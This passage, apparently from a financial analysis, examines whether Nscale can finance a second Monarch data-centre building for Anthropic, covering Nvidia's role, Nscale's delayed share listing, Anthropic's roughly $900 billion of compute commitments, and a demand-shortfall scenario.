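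Nvidia does not seem to have answered this objection in Nscale's case, but there is a reasonable reply. The chips for one Monarch building would cost about $15.7 billion, nearly eight times Nvidia's investment, so most of the money would have to come from lenders and other shareholders who expect to get it back. Anthropic also wants the chips for its own use, to train and run Claude, and its rent would repay the loans. On this view, Nvidia is helping a customer cover the gap between buying the chips and collecting rent, as suppliers in many industries do.

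The reply is strong against the claim that the demand is fake, but weaker against the claim that Nvidia's money distorts other investors' judgment. If Nvidia kept half of the $15.7 billion as profit on the chips, it would earn almost four times the $2 billion it had put into Nscale, so it could lose that whole investment and still make money. An ordinary shareholder has no such profit to offset a loss, so Nvidia's willingness to invest is weak evidence that Nscale's shares are a good buy.

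Some of Anthropic's money may also come from Nvidia, which announced in November 2025 that it would invest up to $10 billion in the company. Nscale, in turn, is taking a stake in one of its own customers, the robot maker Figure AI, as part of their GPU rental deal, according to Deutscher. Some of Nvidia's money could therefore pass through Nscale to Figure, return to Nscale as rent and end up with Nvidia as payment for chips. The amount may be small, but it makes Nscale's contract total a less reliable measure of outside demand.

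Nscale's dependence on Nvidia became a more immediate problem on 12 November, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. Nscale filed its amended prospectus the same day. Venture investors and founders expected Nvidia to make fewer deals without Huang, according to a report by The Information that Dina cites. The report also said that deals at Nscale and Firmus, another data-centre developer, depended on Nvidia continuing to invest at its earlier pace.

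The effect of Huang's departure on Nscale is not yet known. A new chief executive probably could not easily withdraw the $2 billion, since Nvidia had already committed it. The debt guarantee for Building 1 was more at risk, because the companies were still negotiating it two weeks before Huang left. Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep supporting Nscale, which can't buy Nvidia's chips without financing. But a successor who wanted to reduce Nvidia's risks could start with guarantees for young companies that have large debts.

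### The share sale

Nscale planned to raise more money by listing on the New York Stock Exchange under the ticker NSCL. It submitted its first confidential draft prospectus in February 2026, and Goldman Sachs, J.P. Morgan and Morgan Stanley were leading the sale. Bloomberg's sources said in August that Nscale hoped to raise up to $3 billion.

The money from the listing would pay for only a tenth of the $30 billion for Building 1, and Nscale has not reserved it for Monarch. In the prospectus, Nscale says the money is for "general corporate purposes", which include data-centre projects and everyday expenses. The listing's later effects would matter more. A listed company can sell more shares later, and Eastmoney's sources expected a listing to give Nscale access to more kinds of debt. The listing could also lead holders of the convertible notes to exchange them for shares.

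Nscale's valuation has been in dispute since the filing. The Week's *Nscale’s $35bn IPO* (2026) quotes FT Alphaville, a Financial Times blog, which called a proposed $35 billion valuation "heroic" for a company worth $14.6 billion six months earlier. By October Nscale's reported target was about $30 billion, but some investors wanted $16 billion to $19 billion.

The lower range is above the March valuation, but the difference may only reflect new money. Nscale has since agreed to take $3.36 billion from the convertible investors, which would bring the March valuation to about $18 billion. If the proposed valuations include the converted notes, investors were offering roughly that amount. They would be adding almost nothing for the growth in Nscale's contract total from $38 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $100 billion.

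The investors' lower valuation is harsh but defensible, because the contracts are worth something to shareholders only if Nscale can finance them cheaply enough. Investors who hope to buy the shares also benefit from a low price, so their range is partly a bargaining position. The gap still affects how much Nscale could raise for Monarch. Selling shares equal to a tenth of the company would raise $3 billion at Nscale's own valuation and $1.6 billion to $1.9 billion at the investors'.

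The sale then began to fall behind schedule. In October Nscale had passed the 15-day waiting period after its public filing but had not started its roadshow, the meetings at which a company presents its shares to investors. It was still answering comments from the Securities and Exchange Commission, 杨 reports. *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO* (Dina, 2026) first reported Microsoft's withdrawal from the Essex data centre on 18 October, one day before the news of the second Anthropic deal. The withdrawal could lower investors' confidence in Nscale's customers, while the Anthropic deal could raise it.

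In November, the Telegraph reported a possible delay but still gave a valuation of $35 billion, and Reuters relayed the report. The latest reports, from early December, point to March 2027, but the date could change and could even move forward.

Falling share prices at similar companies probably contributed to the delay. Investors sold CoreWeave and Nebius shares heavily in November, and both were still far below their earlier highs in early December, according to Eastmoney. When established neoclouds get cheaper, investors will usually pay less for a new one. *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年 拟至少筹集300亿美元支持数据中心建设* (2026), a second report on Eastmoney's site, also attributes the delay to construction problems at Nscale's projects in Britain and Norway. Those problems are specific to Nscale, so a recovery in CoreWeave's shares might not be enough to revive the sale.

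If Nscale lists in March, the delay will leave it about nine months before Building 1 is due to open at the end of 2027. It will have to order many of the chips and engines well before then, so it needs either loans that do not depend on the listing or more money from existing investors.

### Whether a second deal would help

A second Anthropic contract would help Nscale sell its shares. It would show that Anthropic was willing to commit again after several months of working with Nscale on Building 1, and it would fill another third of a campus that Microsoft had abandoned.

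It could also make each building cheaper. If Building 1's budget has already covered most of the pipelines and other shared works, Building 2 might cost $20.5 billion and bring in about the same rent. This is the only one of the three cost estimates that leaves Nscale a substantial profit after interest and running costs. A lender might consider Building 2 a better project than Building 1, if Building 1 goes ahead.

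Nscale would get no cash from a signed contract until the computers work, unless Anthropic paid some of the rent in advance, and there are no reports that it would. Nscale would have to raise at least $50 billion for the two buildings, or about $60 billion if each cost $30 billion. If it borrowed $19 billion for each, it would still need $13 billion to $22 billion from other sources. Even the lower figure is about four times the planned share sale and almost as much as the company was worth in March.

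Nscale would also depend more on a single customer, Anthropic. The table shows Nscale's contracts at the end of August plus a second $45 billion deal. Microsoft and Anthropic together accounted for $88.4 billion of the August total.

| | 31 August | With a second deal |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's contracts | $44.6 billion | $89.6 billion |
| Anthropic's share of the total | 43% | 60% |
| Microsoft's and Anthropic's combined share | 85% | 90% |

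A second deal would barely change Anthropic and Microsoft's combined share, but it would make Anthropic's contracts worth twice as much as Microsoft's. The two customers are now about equal in size, and if one left, the other would still account for three quarters of what remained. After a second deal, if Anthropic ran into trouble, two buildings on the same remote site would need new tenants at once.

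A bank that had already lent against Anthropic's rent for Building 1 might be close to its limit for one tenant. Nscale would then have to find new lenders or pay its existing ones more. Microsoft's exits from Monarch and Essex show that even a large, wealthy customer doesn't guarantee a full building, although the Monarch plan was only a letter of intent.

On balance, a second contract would add to Nscale's burden unless it had already financed Building 1. Signing early could still make sense if Nscale could withdraw without penalty should it fail to raise the money. Nscale could then show investors a larger contract total while delaying most of the spending. Investors who read the conditions would have reason to discount such a contract, as they seem to have done with the first one.

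Nscale could also lower the amount it needs to raise by letting another company own the chips, as Nvidia does in Anthropic's deal with Lambda. Nscale's own bill for Building 2 might then fall to between $5 billion and $8 billion, but it would have to give up much of the rent. If Nvidia owned these chips too, Nscale would depend on it even more.

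## Anthropic's need for computing and its other commitments

Anthropic is short of computing now, and it has committed to about $900 billion of computing and related infrastructure over the next two decades. A second $45 billion deal with Nscale would add about 5% to that total. Anthropic would probably not pay rent for Building 2 until 2028.

### Why Anthropic would want a second building

Demand for Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code and its work assistant Cowork surprised the company in 2026, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, more than 12 times the figure a year earlier.

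Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment" and has underestimated its needs before, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says a company short of computing can limit usage, delay new customers, or buy scarcer and possibly more expensive computing elsewhere.

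In a November survey by the research firm Futurum, 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. Patience, a Futurum analyst, notes that these limits include plan allowances, so some of the companies may have bought too small a plan. But Futurum counted the same kinds of limit for all three products, and the gap is large enough to suggest that Anthropic is short of computing capacity.

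Anthropic has also been buying computing at short notice, which cost it $5.0 billion in the third quarter, about half of its computing bill. Anthropic says this capacity costs significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. It plans to replace the short-term computing as long-term capacity arrives, so a second Monarch building could save it money even if demand for Claude stopped growing.

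Anthropic's computing cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, including $2.4 billion for serving customers, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Most of the rest presumably went on research and training new models. Anthropic can ease a shortage by moving computers from research to customers, but its next model may then take longer.

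Anthropic has to decide early because it arranges computing 12 to 18 months before the capacity is available. If it signed for Building 2 in December 2026, that lead time would mean an opening between December 2027 and June 2028, close to Nscale's plans. A small error in forecasting growth matters a lot over such a period. In 18 months, demand grows to 1.8 times its original size at 10% a quarter and to three times at 20%.

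Nscale also appeals to Anthropic because it doesn't sell a rival to Claude. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply much of Anthropic's computing but also compete with it. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that they could put their own needs first, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). However, Nscale is much less certain to deliver than these three companies.

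### The main supply agreements

Most of the values, dates and exit rights in the table come from Anthropic's prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Forlini, Sean, 2026) and *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Most of the capacities come from the press and investment commentary. Amazon's is from *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (Axios, 2026), Google and Broadcom's is from inter.capital, and Lambda's is from *Anthropic Signs $35 Billion Cloud Deal With Nvidia-Backed Lambda* (Slashdot, 2026). Lambda's six-year term is also from a press report, *Anthropic signs $35bn computing deal with start-up backed by Nvidia* (Kitson, 2026). A dash marks a term that is unclear or not public.

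| Supplier | Value | Capacity | Chips | Dates | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | About 3.5 gigawatts from 2027, with Broadcom | Google's TPUs | April 2026 to July 2033 | Pays the difference if it spends less than the minimum |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Up to 5 gigawatts | Amazon's Trainium | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
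| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | About 325,000 GPUs in June | Nvidia | May 2026 to 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | – | – | November 2026 to June 2033 | After a breach, or for capacity not yet delivered |
| Broadcom | Probably most of $125.2 billion in leases | With Google | Google's TPUs | Five years | – |
| Nscale, Building 1 | Up to $44.6 billion | 460 megawatts | Nvidia | Six years from late 2027 | If Nscale is late or can't raise the money |
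| Lambda | $34.9 billion | About 350 megawatts | Nvidia | Six years | Can already cancel |
| AMD | – | – | AMD | – | Depends on price, financing and capacity terms |

The Broadcom leases are part of Anthropic Direct, a programme in which Anthropic leases chips and has partners run them in dedicated buildings. One partner is Fluidstack, which develops and operates data centres. Anthropic commits to the building first and to most of the chips later, which gives it more time to see how demand develops than it would have at Monarch, where it would commit to both at once.

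The SpaceX deal has grown a lot since the press first described it. In June, SpaceX's prospectus listed a price of $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs at two sites, Colossus and Colossus II. That is $5.27 per GPU-hour, well below the $7.78 you get by counting only the GPUs at Colossus. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October prospectus put the price at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, which Anthropic expects in December 2026.

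Either company can end the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice, but only after initial periods that end in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. This right to leave could also hurt Anthropic. SpaceX has told regulators that it could easily find other customers for the capacity. If SpaceX gave notice as soon as it could, Anthropic would lose the computers between early April and the end of May 2027, at least half a year before Building 1 is due to open. Building 2 would come too late to fill that gap, but Anthropic has good reason to line up other suppliers when it could lose its largest flexible one.

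In the amendment of 10 November, Anthropic disclosed that it could cancel its $34.9 billion contract with Lambda but had no current intention of doing so. 金融界's *Anthropic新增约100亿美元算力采购承诺 Lambda协议存取消风险* (2026) attributes the right to cancel to Lambda's failure to build the data centre in time, while Patience attributes it to a missed lease deadline. Patience is probably right, because the contract already depended on Lambda securing a lease for the site. Anthropic might also keep its Nscale contract if Nscale fell behind schedule.

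### How much Anthropic has promised, and when it has to pay

Press accounts of Anthropic's total computing commitments range from $517 billion to about $900 billion, mostly because they count different things. Forlini and Kahn both worked from the October prospectus, in which Anthropic had left the overall figure blank. On the same day, Forlini calculated $542 billion to $567 billion and Kahn up to $750 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic filled in $895.4 billion on 2 November and raised this to $900.9 billion on 10 November. The increase from the October estimates does not reflect hundreds of billions of dollars of new deals signed in a week.

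The table below shows when the $900.9 billion falls due. The last column adds a second Nscale deal, assuming that its $45 billion of rent is spread evenly over six years from July 2028.

| Period | Existing commitments | Average per year | Second Nscale deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion | None |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion | $18.8 billion |
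| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion | $26.3 billion |

The second deal would raise Anthropic's total commitments to $945.9 billion, and the two Nscale buildings would account for 9.5% of that. In the busiest years, the second deal's annual rent of $7.5 billion would add about 6% to the average yearly bill.

About three quarters of the $895.4 billion in the 2 November amendment looks firm. The other $213.8 billion was for arrangements that Anthropic could terminate or that depended on conditions such as the supplier finding money, a building or a permit. The Nscale contract is probably one of these, since it commits Nscale only to "best efforts" to obtain financing. This usually means a company must try seriously but does not break the contract if it fails.

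The $900.9 billion total probably excludes the SpaceX payments that Anthropic could avoid by giving notice. Anthropic can't have counted them as conditional, because only $4.3 billion of the conditional sum was due by the end of September 2027, and SpaceX would charge about $12 billion between June and September, when Anthropic could already have left. Cape Fear Advisors' breakdown of the first year also leaves only about $20 billion for SpaceX, roughly the cost of the months that Anthropic cannot cancel. If the avoidable payments were excluded, most of the $120.5 billion would come on top of the $900.9 billion unless either side gave notice.

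The table of obligations in the prospectus omits another $125 billion to $150 billion of Google computing for 2028 to 2031. With both included in full, Anthropic's planned spending would exceed $1 trillion.

### Revenue, cash and the share sale

Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters, but its computing costs grew by 77%:

| | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
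|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.56 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $5.6 billion | $9.86 billion |
| Computing per dollar of revenue | 48 cents | 58 cents |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

Anthropic blames the loss mainly on the $5.0 billion of short-term computing and on $2.0 billion of charges for a donation-matching programme. Those charges used no cash, and without them Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. For the first half of the year, it reported a net loss of $80.7 billion but an operating loss of only $693 million. Nearly all of the net loss therefore came from outside its ordinary business, probably from accounting changes in the value of its securities.

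Cash is not an immediate problem. At the end of September, before raising any money from the public, Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and $14.8 billion in unused credit. This was about twice what it owed for computing over the following year.

Anthropic has since completed the share sale it began preparing in June. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The next day Anthropic sold 980 million at $83, raising $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Krudy's *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 on Nasdaq on 19 November, according to Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026).

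Some of the money from the share sale goes to existing shareholders. If they sold the 23.6 million shares listed in the amendment, Anthropic received about $79 billion before fees. That would bring its cash and short-term investments to about $211 billion, not counting its spending after September or a separate $26 billion share placement. The sale also makes Anthropic look like a safer tenant to Nscale's lenders.

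### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

The main criticism of these commitments, from Kahn, is that Anthropic owes much of the money whether or not it uses the computers, while many of its customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. About 80% of its revenue in the first half came from businesses that pay by usage. At the end of June, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than a sixth of what Anthropic must pay for computing in the year from October.

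The criticism is mostly right, and Anthropic concedes part of it. In its prospectus, Anthropic writes, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly", but it also expects its growth rate to decline. A price war would hurt it even if every customer stayed, because revenue could fall while usage rose. Anthropic also estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months came from customers who broke its usage policy, and it may lose some of that revenue by enforcing the policy.

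But Kahn overstates how much Anthropic must spend. He reports that it has pledged "at least" $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft. That is exactly the sum of the minimums for Amazon, Google and Microsoft in the October prospectus and the $120.5 billion maximum for SpaceX. Anthropic could avoid most of the SpaceX amount by giving notice.

The most obvious reply to the criticism is Anthropic's growth. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which normally means that existing customers, as a group, spend nine times as much as they did a year earlier. Customers are free to leave, but so far they have spent much more. Anthropic is also offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimums, which would directly reduce the mismatch.

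Past growth is weaker evidence about 2028, though. Quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, compared with $6.8 billion in the second. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Anthropic would take in $193.6 billion over the next four quarters if revenue kept growing at 47% a quarter, but $81.7 billion if the growth rate kept falling as steeply as it just did.

The lower figure would still cover the $70.7 billion due for computing that year, but not Anthropic's other costs as well, which are about $23 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, excluding the donation charges. Anthropic would be about $12 billion short and could easily pay that from its cash. The shortfall would grow later, because revenue on this path levels off at about $84 billion a year while the average computing bill rises to $117 billion.

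Staggered delivery gives Anthropic time but doesn't remove the risk. Payments generally begin as suppliers deliver, so Anthropic won't owe decades of rent at once if demand weakens next year. It can also stop signing new contracts, including one for Building 2. Once it has signed a contract, however, later delivery helps only if revenue grows enough to cover the rent by the time payments begin.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described a more cautious approach than the totals suggest. In December 2025 he said that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still pay if demand falls short. He argued that buying too little computing would send customers to competitors, and buying too much could leave Anthropic unable to pay for it. The rule is sensible, but Anthropic had signed at most about $105 billion of its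 commitments by the end of that month, and outsiders can't check whether it applied the rule to the other $796 billion.

### If demand falls 25% short

The simple case below covers one year from July 2028, with Building 2 open. Anthropic's costs are $117 billion for existing commitments (the average for that period), $37 billion for SpaceX, $7.5 billion for Building 2 and $75 billion for everything else. The case assumes that Anthropic expects $260 billion of revenue, nearly four times its third-quarter rate, which keeps computing's share of revenue close to its present level. The expected revenue and the $75 billion are invented.

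Without Building 2, Anthropic would have about 5% less computing. The example assumes that it would also lose about 5% of its sales if demand were strong. If demand were weak, it would have enough computing with or without the building.

| Anthropic's choice | Demand as expected | Demand 25% lower |
|---|---|---|
| Signs for Building 2 and keeps SpaceX | $23.5 billion profit | $41.5 billion loss |
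| Does not sign and keeps SpaceX | $18.9 billion profit | $34 billion loss |
| Signs and gives SpaceX notice on the first day | Not needed | $13.5 billion loss |

The critics are right that a profit can quickly become a loss. In the weak case, revenue falls by $65 billion, and without cancellations Anthropic's costs don't fall at all. It would lose money if demand were more than about 9% below plan.

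Building 2 adds only $7.5 billion to the loss, and Anthropic would lose $34 billion without it. Cancelling the SpaceX deal would save about $28 billion in the first year, almost four times what Building 2 adds. If a dollar buys the same amount of computing from every supplier, Anthropic would still have 77% of its planned capacity to serve 75% of its planned demand.

The second deal is still risky. Anthropic would gain $4.6 billion from it in the strong case and lose $7.5 billion in the weak one. If these were the only two outcomes, signing would be profitable on average only if the strong case had at least a 62% chance. Anthropic might accept worse odds, since customers it turned away could stay with a competitor for years, and spare computers would still be useful for research.

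Nscale's difficulties could protect Anthropic in a general downturn. If lenders lost confidence in AI before Nscale had financed Building 2, Nscale would probably fail to raise the money, and Anthropic could leave, assuming the second contract had the same conditions as the first. Lending may already be tightening. Elon Musk wrote in October that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies that depend on AI data centres, although his company SpaceX competes with them for customers. Patience reports that in November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said Nvidia's support for neoclouds would be "disciplined and selective" and would apply only once they had their own financing and capacity in operation.

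If Anthropic alone lost customers, other AI companies would probably still want the computers, and Anthropic might be able to sublet them if the contract allowed it. An industry-wide downturn would hurt Anthropic most if it came after Nscale had opened Building 2 on schedule. Anthropic would then have no missed deadline or failed loan as grounds for leaving the contract, and few other companies would want to take over the rent.
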